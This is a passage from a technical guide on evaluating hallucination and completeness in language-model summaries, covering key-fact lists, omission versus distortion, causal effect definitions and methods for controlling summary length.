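| The closure starts on 3 March | correct | correct |
| It should last about eight months | correct | omitted |
| An inspection found cracks in two supports | correct | correct |
| Repairs should cost £2.4 million | correct | omitted |
| The county will pay half | distorted | omitted |
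| Drivers will have to take the ring road | correct | omitted |
| The detour adds about ten minutes | correct | omitted |
| Pedestrians and cyclists can use a footbridge | omitted | omitted |
| Price said nobody had asked the shopkeepers | omitted | omitted |

The detailed summary gets seven facts right, distorts one and omits two. The brief summary gets three right and omits seven. The per-claim hallucination rate was 20% for the detailed summary and zero for the brief one, but the list shows that the brief summary does better on who pays only because it leaves that fact out.

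Each column adds up to ten because every fact stays on the list whatever the model writes. If the model leaves a fact out, that fact counts as omitted. A model can still lower its share of distorted facts by leaving out facts it would otherwise distort, but its share of omitted facts then rises by the same amount.

The fixed list also lets a researcher track each fact across the two conditions. Suppose a researcher has 100 documents with ten key facts each and compares an ordinary prompt with a new one.

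| With the ordinary prompt | New prompt: correct | New prompt: distorted | New prompt: omitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 5 | 95 | 700 |
| Distorted | 10 | 25 | 25 | 60 |
| Omitted | 30 | 0 | 210 | 240 |
| Total | 640 | 30 | 330 | 1,000 |

Distortions fell by half, from 60 to 30. The new prompt removed 35 of the original distortions, but it corrected only 10 and left the other 25 facts out of the summaries. It also left out 95 facts that the model had previously reported correctly. A hallucination rate would show the fall in distortions but not the omissions.

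### What the list leaves out and who writes it

A fixed list of key facts can't catch additions unrelated to anything on it. The detailed Harwick summary has Price warning about lost trade, which the source never reports and the table above doesn't include. A different annotator might call this a distortion of the remark about shopkeepers, so the rules should settle such cases in advance. In the study by Seethakantha and colleagues, the entire reduction in errors was in unsupported additions, so a list of key facts alone might have shown no improvement. A list also misses mistakes in minor details it doesn't include. Researchers therefore still need to check every claim in the summaries and separately report unsupported claims that fall outside the list.

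The results also depend on who chooses the facts. A commuter would put the ring road near the top of the list for the Harwick story, and a shopkeeper would want Price's objection. *FineSurE* recommends lists written by people who know the priorities of the field, such as medicine or sales, and uses a model to write them when none are available. For individual news summaries, its completeness scores correlated at 0.69 with human scores when people wrote the lists, and at 0.57 when GPT-4 did. For ranking 25 summarisation systems, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.91, so lists written by a model may be good enough for comparing averages. Whoever writes the list should do so before seeing any summaries, because otherwise it may favour the facts that one condition includes.

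Deciding whether a summary conveys a fact is a further source of error. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests this without a judge by changing the fact in the source, keeping the summary the same, and measuring how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. For example, if the source says that repairs will cost £2.4 million, changing that figure should make a summary that reports it much less probable, but should make little difference to a summary that doesn't mention the cost.

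The most faithful model is often not the most complete. When *FineSurE* scored eight models' summaries of 100 news articles, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most faithful, GPT-4 Turbo the most complete and GPT-4o the most concise. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on both faithfulness and completeness.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors count omissions as well as hallucinations. In 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were testing.

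Their headline figures are a hallucination rate of 1.47% (191 of 12,999 sentences in the notes) and an omission rate of 3.45% (1,712 of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts). There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, 3.8 per note compared with 0.4, but the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the denominators differ. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

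Like a fixed list, the number of sentences in the transcript gives the omission rate a denominator that the model can't change. But dividing by it also makes the rate look small, because many sentences in a consultation contain nothing that belongs in a note.

Each experiment covered 25 notes, so the raw counts are comparable. These are three of the changes that Asgari and colleagues report.

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
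|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | 4 to 1 (major only) | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extracting facts before writing the note (3 to 5) | 9 to 54 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings for structured notes (6 to 11) | 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

After the first change, major hallucinations and omissions both fell, so the model didn't avoid serious errors just by writing less. After the second, everything got worse. In the third, new prompts removed 137 of 191 omissions but reduced hallucinations only from four to three, so the change would look almost worthless in a test that counted only hallucinations.

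Other changes involved a trade-off. Omissions fell between experiment 1, which used the company's original prompt, and experiment 8, but hallucinations rose slightly, and most of the new ones were minor. Notes that doctors wrote from the same kind of transcripts had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. With 25 notes per experiment and 18 experiments to choose from, differences of a few hallucinations could easily be due to chance. The large falls in omissions are much stronger evidence of a real effect.

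### Training on factuality scores

The choice of score matters even more when researchers use it to train a model, because training favours anything that raises it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, as described earlier, rewarding precision alone made answers more accurate but less relevant, and adding a term for relevance helped at little cost in precision. The paper's full reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T is

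reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional claim add less to the score than the one before. In the third term, preference is 1 if a language model judges the answer better and more relevant than a reference model's answer, and 0 if not.

The weight λ serves much the same purpose as K. The first term is 0.909 and the logarithm is 2.40 for the summary with 10 correct claims, compared with 0.878 and 3.61 for the one with 36 correct claims out of 40. If preference is equal, the longer summary gets the higher reward whenever λ is above about 0.026.

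The weight also determines how likely a claim must be to be supported before adding it raises the expected reward. Starting from 10 correct claims, an eleventh must have a chance above 91% when λ is zero, 82% when λ is 0.1 and 44% when λ is 1. With F1@K at K = 30, the threshold is 25%. Developers who want a cautious model should therefore choose a different weight from those who want a thorough one.

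Later work uses similar safeguards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes its detail and relevance terms as a way to prevent overly short answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws up a checklist of facts before training. It also rewards general quality and penalises excessive length, because a model could otherwise satisfy the checklist by writing as much as possible.

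Adding these terms doesn't guarantee that a model becomes both more accurate and more informative. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tried to reproduce a reward of this kind with a smaller budget of 400 training steps. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual prompts, about a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed. Including the relevance term changed the scores for long answers by less than two points. The judge preferred the trained model's answers in only about a third of cases, and the relevance term supplied roughly a tenth of the total reward, so the term may have been too weak to have much effect. The short training run could also explain the small gains.

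### Plotting errors against completeness

Every combined score contains a number, such as K or λ, that sets how many errors an extra fact can offset. A researcher can avoid choosing this number by plotting each condition as a point, with completeness on one axis and the share of unsupported claims on the other. Claims that match nothing on the list of key facts should count as errors, so that the error share includes inventions.

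A condition that is more complete and has fewer errors is better for any reader who cares about both. More often, the intervention lowers both errors and completeness, and the researcher needs to know whether the ordinary model would have made as few errors if it had said as little. To find out, the researcher can run the ordinary prompt several times, asking for a different level of detail each time, and draw a curve through the results, as with the control curve for copying. Suppose the results are as follows.

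| Condition | Completeness | Unsupported claims | Ordinary prompt at the same completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, brief | 30% | 1.0% | – |
| Ordinary prompt, medium | 50% | 2.0% | – |
| Ordinary prompt, full | 70% | 4.0% | – |
| New prompt A | 50% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| New prompt B | 40% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A and B look about equally good, with error rates 2.5 and 2.4 points lower than those of the full summaries. But asking for medium-length summaries with the ordinary prompt would have lowered the rate by 2.0 points, so A improves on the curve by only 0.5 points. B is slightly above the curve, so simply asking for less detail would have worked at least as well.

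Readers can also apply their own requirements to the plot. A hospital that needs at least 60% of the key facts can't use A or B as they stand, however few errors they make. The researcher could ask for more detail with A and draw a second curve. If the two curves cross, one prompt is more accurate for brief summaries and the other for fuller ones, which a single score would not show.

Two conditions can be equally complete but state different facts. Prompt A and the ordinary prompt might each cover half the list, with A covering the easier half, and that difference could account for some or all of the 0.5-point improvement. A table that tracks each fact across the two conditions, like the one above, would show whether this had happened.

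## Which effect the comparison should estimate

When a new prompt lowers the hallucination rate, "the effect of the prompt" can mean the drop for the summaries readers get, the drop that would remain if both prompts produced summaries of the same length, or the drop on facts that the model reports with both prompts. One of these can be zero when another is large.

### How an intervention reaches the error rate

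In this diagram, arrows run from causes to effects.

```
source difficulty ─────────────────┐
        │                          │
        ▼                          ▼
length and content ───────────► errors
        ▲                          ▲
        │                          │
   intervention ───────────────────┘
```

The intervention changes how long a summary is and which facts it contains, and both affect the number of errors. The intervention can also affect errors directly, for example if a prompt makes the model reread each figure before writing it down. Source difficulty affects the content and the errors, because a model may write more about a complicated contract than about a simple one and also misread more of it. (The diagram is about true errors, so it leaves out the judge.)

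No arrow leads to the intervention, because the researcher chooses the prompt. If both conditions use the same documents, their difficulty can't explain a difference in the overall rate, but it can explain a difference among summaries selected by length or content.

### Total, controlled and fixed-content effects

The total effect is the whole difference the intervention makes, by any route. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) gives an example of why someone might want to estimate only part of it. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots, so the pill's total effect could look harmless even if the pill directly causes clots. Likewise, the earlier prompt made the model hallucinate more on both easy and hard claims, but lowered the overall hallucination rate because it steered the model towards easy ones.

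A controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when the researcher sets length or content to the same value in both conditions. If Y is the error rate and Z is the length or content, then

total effect = average Y with the new prompt − average Y with the ordinary prompt

controlled direct effect at z = average Y with the new prompt and Z set to z − average Y with the ordinary prompt and Z set to z

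The controlled direct effect can depend on z. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong in 100-word summaries with either prompt, but in 300-word summaries the new prompt lowers the rate from 4% to 3%. The effect is then zero at 100 words and −1 percentage point at 300, so a reported effect means little without the length.

Summaries of the same length can still differ in content, since a model can fill 100 words with easier facts. To hold the content constant, the researcher would have to tell the model what to include in both conditions. A prompt that works by changing what the model includes would then have little effect.

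Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which keeps Z at whatever value it would have had without the treatment. For summaries, this means giving the model the new prompt but having it cover the facts it chose with the ordinary one. Measuring this in people usually fails because researchers can rarely test the same person with and without a treatment. A model can easily summarise a document twice, but someone still has to make it cover the facts it would have dropped under the new prompt.

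The fixed-content effect compares error rates only on facts that the model states in both conditions, so it doesn't require forcing the model to include anything. The idea comes from principal stratification, which groups people by what would happen to them under each treatment (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002, introduced the method). *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) applies it to drug trials that measure quality of life when some patients die. Patients who die have no quality of life to measure, so the drug's effect on it is defined only for patients who would survive with or without the drug. Similarly, a fact that a summary leaves out is neither right nor wrong in that summary.

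### A lower rate without better accuracy

Suppose a model states 100 facts with its ordinary prompt. With a new prompt, it states 60 of them and adds no others.

| Facts | Number | Wrong, ordinary prompt | Wrong, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with both prompts | 60 | 1.2 (2%) | 1.2 (2%) |
| Stated only with the ordinary prompt | 40 | 4.0 (10%) | – |
| All stated facts | 100, then 60 | 5.2 (5.2%) | 1.2 (2.0%) |

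The total effect is −3.2 points, a fall of more than 60%, but the fixed-content effect is zero.

The opposite can also happen. If a model states 60 facts with a 2% error rate, and a new prompt halves that rate to 1% but also makes the model add 20 harder facts with a 5% error rate, the overall rate is still (0.6 + 1.0) ÷ 80 = 2%. The total effect is zero, even though the model makes half as many errors on the original 60 facts.

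Both examples follow from one equation. Let d be the share of the ordinary prompt's facts that the new prompt drops, and a the share of the new prompt's facts that are additions. Then

total effect = fixed-content effect + a × (error rate of added facts − error rate of shared facts, new prompt) − d × (error rate of dropped facts − error rate of shared facts, ordinary prompt)

In the first example, this is 0 + 0 − 0.4 × (10 − 2), or −3.2. In the second, it is −1 + 0.25 × (5 − 1), or zero.

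A fixed-content effect of zero doesn't include the new prompt's effect on the 40 dropped facts. If the researcher made the model state all 100 facts with the new prompt, it might get 10% of those 40 wrong, as it did with the old prompt, or only 5%. At 5%, the overall rate would be 3.2% and the controlled direct effect would be −2 points. The researcher can't tell from the existing summaries which is true.

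### The danger of comparing similar outputs

Comparing only summaries of similar length can create a difference where none exists, because the intervention helped to determine which summaries are short.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, demonstrate the problem with a survey of about 1,200 people. Participants read a biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee for the US Supreme Court. Reading this lowered support for keeping her in her post by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

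Participants then rated her ideology. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257 among those who placed her within a point of themselves on a seven-point scale, and to lower it by 0.460 among everyone else. Both results are biased because the endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the endorsement group than in the group without it. Randomisation had made the full groups comparable, but selecting people by an answer that the endorsement had influenced undid this. Controlling for ideological distance instead of splitting the sample by it shrank the estimate to −0.057, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

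The same thing can happen with summaries. Suppose we have 100 easy and 100 hard documents. Whatever the prompt or length, 1% of the claims are wrong in a summary of an easy document and 6% in a summary of a hard one. The ordinary prompt produces long summaries of all the hard documents and half the easy ones. A terse prompt produces long summaries of half the hard documents and none of the easy ones. These are the average error rates of the summaries.

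| Summaries compared | Ordinary prompt | Terse prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Short | 1.0% (50 easy) | 2.7% (100 easy, 50 hard) |
| Long | 4.3% (50 easy, 100 hard) | 6.0% (50 hard) |

The terse prompt does not change accuracy, but it looks 1.7 points worse at both lengths because the short group gains hard documents and the long group loses its easy ones.

Comparing document by document gives the right answer here. With either prompt, fifty easy documents get short summaries with a 1% error rate, and fifty hard ones get long summaries with a 6% error rate. Adjusting for difficulty would also work, but only if the researcher could measure it.

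Similar average lengths don't make the selection safe, because a prompt can lengthen some summaries and shorten others. Montgomery and colleagues point out that failing to find a significant difference between conditions doesn't prove the treatment had no effect on the variable. They also found that 35 of the 75 experimental studies they reviewed from three leading political science journals selected or adjusted for something the treatment could have changed.

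Leaving out empty answers is a common form of selection. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained Llama 3.1 8B with several published methods. One of them, FAITH, shortened the model's answers to open-ended factual requests to about one word. If an answer without claims scores zero, the average share of supported claims is 10.1% with FAITH, compared with 61.8% for the original model. Leaving out the answers without claims raises FAITH's figure to 78.1%, but only about one answer in eight remains. A model that barely answers therefore seems to be the most accurate.

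### Why people are harder to pair than summaries

Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment with a problem similar to that of unstated facts. Election officials received an e-mail asking about voter ID rules, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. They answered 70.5% of the e-mails with white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but they could not measure friendliness when an official did not reply. If the less friendly officials ignored e-mails with Latino names, the replies to those e-mails could seem friendlier than they would if everyone had answered.

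The fair comparison is among officials who would have replied to either name, but researchers can't tell from the reply rates which officials these are or how many there are. They could be anywhere from 35.3% to 64.8% of all officials. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains more generally that randomisation shows how many people survive under each treatment, but not how many would survive under both. Without further assumptions, researchers can only put bounds on the effect in that group.

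In a summarisation test, the model can summarise every document with both prompts, so the researcher can see which facts appear with each. This is a big advantage, and it also answers much of the criticism in *Conditional separable effects* (2020) that effects like these apply to a group whose members and size are unknown.

That paper's alternative is to split the treatment into two parts, one that affects survival and one that affects the outcome of interest. In a summarisation pipeline, one model could select the facts and another could write them up. A researcher could change the writing model and keep the selection model, which would hold the content constant without the need to identify shared facts afterwards. This works only if the new writing model includes the facts it receives. If a single prompt changes both selection and wording, there may be no sensible way to split the treatment.

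### Pairing facts across conditions

Estimating the fixed-content effect requires deciding when claims in two summaries are about the same fact. A fixed list of key facts, as described earlier, makes this simple. Pairing claims by source fact matches "the county will pay half" with "the county will pay the full bill", so a change from the wrong claim to the right one counts as a correction. Pairing only claims with the same meaning would miss the correction, because the two claims differ in meaning.

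The earlier example of 1,000 key facts from 100 documents shows how this works.

| Facts | Number | Distorted, ordinary prompt | Distorted, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with both prompts | 640 | 35 (5.5%) | 30 (4.7%) |
| Dropped by the new prompt | 120 | 25 (20.8%) | – |
| Added by the new prompt | 30 | – | 0 |
| All stated facts | 760, then 670 | 60 (7.9%) | 30 (4.5%) |

The total effect is −3.4 points and the fixed-content effect is −0.8. Of the other 2.6 points of the fall, 2.4 come from dropping facts that the model often got wrong and 0.2 from adding facts that it got right. The fixed-content effect is uncertain because the new prompt corrected ten shared facts and got five wrong that had been right, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

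The comparison also needs a rule for vague claims. If both summaries must state the county's share, "the county will help to pay" counts as an omission, so a prompt that makes summaries vaguer doesn't appear to correct errors.

Invented claims, such as Price's supposed warning about lost trade, match nothing on the list, so the fixed-content effect misses any reduction in them. Measuring that reduction requires a separate count of invented claims in each condition.

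### Facts that appear only in some runs

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different summaries of the same document. If the Harwick footbridge appears in 70% of runs with one prompt and 50% with another, it can't be clearly classed as a shared fact or a dropped one. If the researcher pairs the runs at random, both summaries will mention the footbridge in 35% of pairs. With other ways of pairing, the figure could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

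*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less arbitrary pairing, in which the models under comparison use the same random numbers, in practice by running with the same random seed. Any given set of random numbers then determines what each model would have written. This changes only the pairing, and each model's outputs remain as varied as before. In tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it reduced the number of samples needed for a comparison by up to 75%.

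The method should also work for two prompts given to one model, but it may help less with summaries. The proofs that it needs fewer samples cover only single-token answers. In a longer text, the two versions soon differ by a word, and after that the model uses the same random numbers to pick words for different sentences.

The choice of pairing can decide the result. Suppose a model is run ten times with its ordinary prompt, and all ten summaries state who will pay for the Harwick repairs, two of them incorrectly. With a cautious prompt and the same random numbers, the summaries from those two runs omit the fact, and the other eight state it correctly.

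| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that state who pays | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong, in runs paired by random numbers where both state it | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, in runs paired at random where both state it | 20% | 0% |
| Runs that state it correctly | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Pairing by random numbers treats each run as a separate case and shows no improvement, while pairing at random treats the fact as the same case in every run and shows a 20-point improvement. The last row shows that the model gives the right answer no more often than before and has only stopped giving the wrong one.

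For random pairing, a researcher can estimate the effect without forming any pairs. For each fact, let qA and qB be the shares of runs that state it in the two conditions, and eA and eB the shares of those statements that are wrong. Then

fixed-content effect = Σ qA × qB × (eB − eA) ÷ Σ qA × qB

The estimate gives the most weight to facts that the model nearly always states and no weight to facts that it never states in one condition. It can still include some selective omission, as the cautious prompt shows.

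### Whether omission counts as an improvement

For a reader who needs few errors, leaving out doubtful facts is an improvement. A summary has to leave most things out anyway, and a doctor may prefer to look up a dose in the record rather than read a wrong one in the summary. Leaving out the right facts also takes some skill. If the model in the 100-fact example had dropped 40 facts at random, its error rate would have stayed at 5.2%. The rate fell to 2.0% because the dropped facts were five times as likely to be wrong as the ones it kept. The omissions may have reflected the model's uncertainty about those facts, or the prompt may have discouraged a risky kind of fact, such as figures.

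But leaving facts out is not evidence that the model reads the source better. If the doctor asks about one of the 40 omitted facts, the answer may be wrong as often as before. Researchers can check this by asking the model about the omitted facts with both prompts, though answering a question is not quite the same task as writing a summary.

The two can be hard to tell apart in training results. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tested two small models on FACTS Grounding, the test of document-based answers described earlier. After training, MiMo-7B's share of supported claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but its claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Qwen3-4B's share rose from 83.6% to 92.6%, and its claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.5.

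Omission could account for all of this. If MiMo kept 6.2 of its original claims and got no more of them right, the 8 it dropped would need to have had an error rate of about 23%, which is high but possible. The reward also encouraged short answers. An answer earned a full point only if every claim in it was supported, and lost at most 0.2 for being uninformative. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, cutting an answer from 14 claims to 6 raises the chance of earning the point from 49% to 74%. That adds about 0.25 points on average, more than the largest penalty.

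*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* treats very brief answers as a failure but concludes that the right balance between accuracy and detail depends on the application.

A reader can make that choice more precisely by working out how many correct statements an intervention removes for each wrong one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports another example, using a training method called FLAME. On 1,000 short factual questions without a source document, FLAME increased the number Llama declined from 812 to 851. Llama gave 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer correct ones, which raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%.

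| Case | Fewer wrong | Fewer correct | Correct lost per wrong avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 100 facts | 4.0 | 36.0 | 9 |
| MiMo-7B, per answer | 1.8 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, per answer | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| FLAME, per 1,000 questions | 37 | 2 | 0.05 |

The new prompt in the 100-fact example is worthwhile only for a reader who would give up nine correct facts to avoid one false one. FLAME's extra caution gives up almost no correct facts, so nearly anyone should prefer it, even though there is no sign that the model knows more.

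The share of a model's claims that are supported can rise even when the model says more. With a larger reward for detail, the model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* made 88% more supported claims than before training, and the share of supported claims was 22 points higher, but its answers won only 45.7% of comparisons with the original model's. Omission can't fully explain the higher share, but unless the same facts are compared before and after training, a change in content still could.

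### Matching the effect to the question

Drug regulators face the same ambiguity, because patients in trials stop treatment, take other medicines or die. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) recommends that researchers define the effect they want to estimate before they design the trial, and describes several strategies for doing so. Four of these correspond closely to questions about summaries. The last column gives the answers for the 100-fact example.

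| Question | What to estimate | FDA strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the summaries that readers get have a lower error rate? | total effect | treatment policy | 5.2% to 2.0% |
| Would the rate fall if summaries had to include all 100 facts? | controlled direct effect | hypothetical | unknown without another experiment |
| Does the model report the same facts more accurately? | fixed-content effect | principal stratum | 2.0% to 2.0% |
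| Will readers get more of the facts right? | total effect on the share of facts stated correctly | composite | 94.8% to 58.8% |

The composite strategy counts an omission as a failure, much as a trial might count a death as the worst possible outcome. The FDA considers it inappropriate to report only the average among survivors when a treatment affects survival. A per-claim rate has the same weakness on its own, because it averages over only the facts that the summary includes.

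Under the guidance, a trial that ignores whether patients took extra medicine should also report how many did, and one that studies a principal stratum should report the size of that group, if possible. The equivalent figures for summaries would be the number of claims in each condition and the share of facts that the model stated in both conditions.

The data researchers need also depends on which effect they want to estimate. A yes-or-no verdict on each summary is enough to estimate the total effect on the any-error rate. For the fixed-content effect, they need both summaries of every document and a record of how each fact is handled in each summary, including when it is left out.

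## Holding length fixed: instructions, truncation, matching and regression

Researchers can test whether an intervention would still help if summaries stayed the same length by giving both conditions the same word limit, truncating the finished summaries, comparing only summaries of similar length, or using regression to estimate and remove the effect of length. Each method measures something narrower than the intervention's total effect, because the intervention itself may have changed the length. The methods can also give different results for the same summaries.

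### The same word limit in every condition

Giving a model a word limit does not guarantee a summary of that length. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models and found that they overshoot short limits and fall short of long ones. For 21 of them, length control became markedly worse as the input got longer, which is a problem for summarising long documents. A limit on the number of sentences controls length even less precisely, because sentences vary in length. *On the Trade-off between Redundancy and Local Coherence in Summarization* (2022) calls comparisons based on sentence count highly unreliable and instead requires the number of tokens in each summary to fall within a set range.

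Even if the summaries in both conditions stay within the limit, the instruction itself may change accuracy. Most models in *Phare* (2025), a test based on questions rather than documents, hallucinated more when told to be concise. To check whether the judge was favouring long answers, the researchers reviewed 50 verdicts on answers written with the instruction and 50 on answers written without it. They found three errors in each group, which rules out a large bias but not a small one.

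In a test on news summaries, a 50-word limit seemed to have the opposite effect. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of unfaithful summaries fell from 7.20% without the limit to 5.04% with it. The judges gave one verdict per summary, so some of the fall may be because shorter summaries make fewer claims. Six models wrote summaries without the limit, but one of them, Jais-70B, wrote none with it. If Jais had a rate of 18% without the limit, its absence would account for the whole fall, so a fair comparison would leave it out of both conditions.

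How a prompt asks for a given length also matters. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) compared prompts that request a summary of a given length. Its structured prompts are meant to keep summaries closer to the target, and one of them also received the highest faithfulness score from a judge model, 0.96 out of 1.

A researcher can separate the effect of the limit from that of the intervention by running both prompts with and without the limit. Suppose 4.0% of claims are unsupported with the ordinary prompt and 2.5% with the new one, but with a 100-word limit the rates are 3.0% and 2.5%. The new prompt's advantage shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5, and the smaller figure applies only to summaries of about 100 words.

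### Cutting to a common length

Cutting every summary at the same point makes the lengths equal without changing the instructions. According to *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020), the standard evaluation for DUC 2004, a shared summarisation task, cut summaries at 75 characters. Its score rewarded overlap with a human-written summary and did not penalise length. Researchers later stopped cutting summaries and switched to a more balanced score.

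Truncating the detailed Harwick summary to 27 words, the length of the brief one, leaves only its opening sentence and a stray "The". That sentence makes four claims, all supported, so the detailed summary's hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, the same as the brief summary's. Truncating it to 40 words would keep the error about who pays and add a new one, because the text would end by giving the repair bill as "£2.4".

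Broken sentences bother readers as well as judges. In *Learning Non-Autoregressive Models from Search for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (2022), three people compared 50 pairs of headlines. In each pair, one headline had been cut to length and the system had written the other to length. They clearly preferred the headlines written to length, both overall and for fluency and completeness. Cutting at the end of a sentence, or comparing the first ten claims of each summary, avoids fragments but leaves a small difference in length.

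A more serious problem is that the start of a long summary may differ in content from a summary written to be short. A model limited to 50 words may include the facts it is most confident in, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for answers from memory, whereas a model given 300 words may use the first 50 for background. Truncation therefore compares only the accuracy of openings, and would miss most of the benefit of the chunk-by-chunk summarisation method described earlier, which helped mainly towards the end of summaries.

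*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) truncated summaries at between 128 and 384 tokens, depending on how much of the book they covered. It also asked judges to treat each summary's length as a budget and to say which summary had used its budget better. That instruction makes sense for comparing overall quality but not hallucinations, because whether a claim is supported doesn't depend on the summary's length.

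### Comparing within length bands

Researchers can also leave the outputs unchanged, sort them into bands by length and compare the conditions within each band. Singhal, Xu and colleagues did this in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on a reward model that predicts what people prefer. They used bands of 20 tokens, calculated how much the average reward rose within each band, and averaged those gains, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

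| Training data | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain | Gain within bands | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, nearly all of the improvement seems to come from writing more, because only 2% of it remained within bands of similar length. But few answers from before and after training were the same length, so the 2% depends on the few bands that contain both. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model. Its answers averaged 120 tokens, much closer to the original model's 100, and 15% of its smaller gain remained within bands. This supports the conclusion that length mattered most, but not the exact figure of 2%.

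Wide bands do not fully remove the length difference. Suppose the error rate rises by one point for every 100 words in both conditions. If, within a band from 100 to 200 words, one condition averages 120 words and the other 180, their error rates will differ by 0.6 points because of length alone. Narrower bands reduce this difference but contain fewer summaries. As with any selection by length, the summaries in a band may also come from harder documents in one condition than in the other.

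The rate within each band should be a per-claim rate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one 13-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with at least one hallucination rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. If errors were independent and equally common per claim, six times as many claims in the longest responses would produce the same rise.

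Pooling several models can create a pattern that has little to do with length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models on chest X-rays, 59.1% of the shortest fifth of responses contained hallucinations. The rate fell to 34.6% in the next fifth and rose to 97.3% in the longest. One model, BiomedCLIP, wrote many of the shortest responses and raised the rate there. A straight line fitted across all five groups would miss the drop in the second fifth, and its slope would partly reflect which model wrote the text.

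### Matching pairs

Matching compares pairs of outputs with similar lengths. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) tested whether a structured psychological account of a patient's problem helps a model write fictional case descriptions. It paired descriptions of the same invented patient written with and without the account, and kept the pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 words. The median difference in length was 16 words, and the account's effects on the most relevant ratings remained large.

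Pairing by document holds the source constant, which bands do not, but the researcher loses every document whose two summaries differ too much in length. Suppose a new prompt halves the error rate on long documents and makes their summaries a third shorter, but changes nothing on short documents, where both prompts produce about 80 words. A researcher who matches on length will keep only the short documents and find no effect.

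Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, avoid this loss by choosing, for each answer from the model under test, a reference answer in the same length interval. With this matching, training on human preferences still improved the TÜLU 2 models, but by less than in the ordinary test. For summaries, a researcher could add requests for several different lengths to the ordinary prompt, then match each summary from the new prompt to the one closest in length. The comparison would then include any effect of the length request.

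*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) has a useful way to test whether matching has worked. It matched hallucinated answers with clean ones by length, then checked how well length alone could still tell them apart. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A researcher comparing two prompts can do the same by trying to guess from length which prompt produced each summary. (Matching hallucinated summaries with clean ones would not work for that comparison, because it would fix the hallucination rate in advance.)

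### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A regression uses all the outputs, including those without a counterpart of similar length. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) fitted a model that predicts which of two summaries people prefer, based on which systems produced them and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. After this adjustment, the lead of systems trained on human feedback over human-written summaries shrank but did not disappear.

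Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the same idea to AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The raw score is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. They model that probability as

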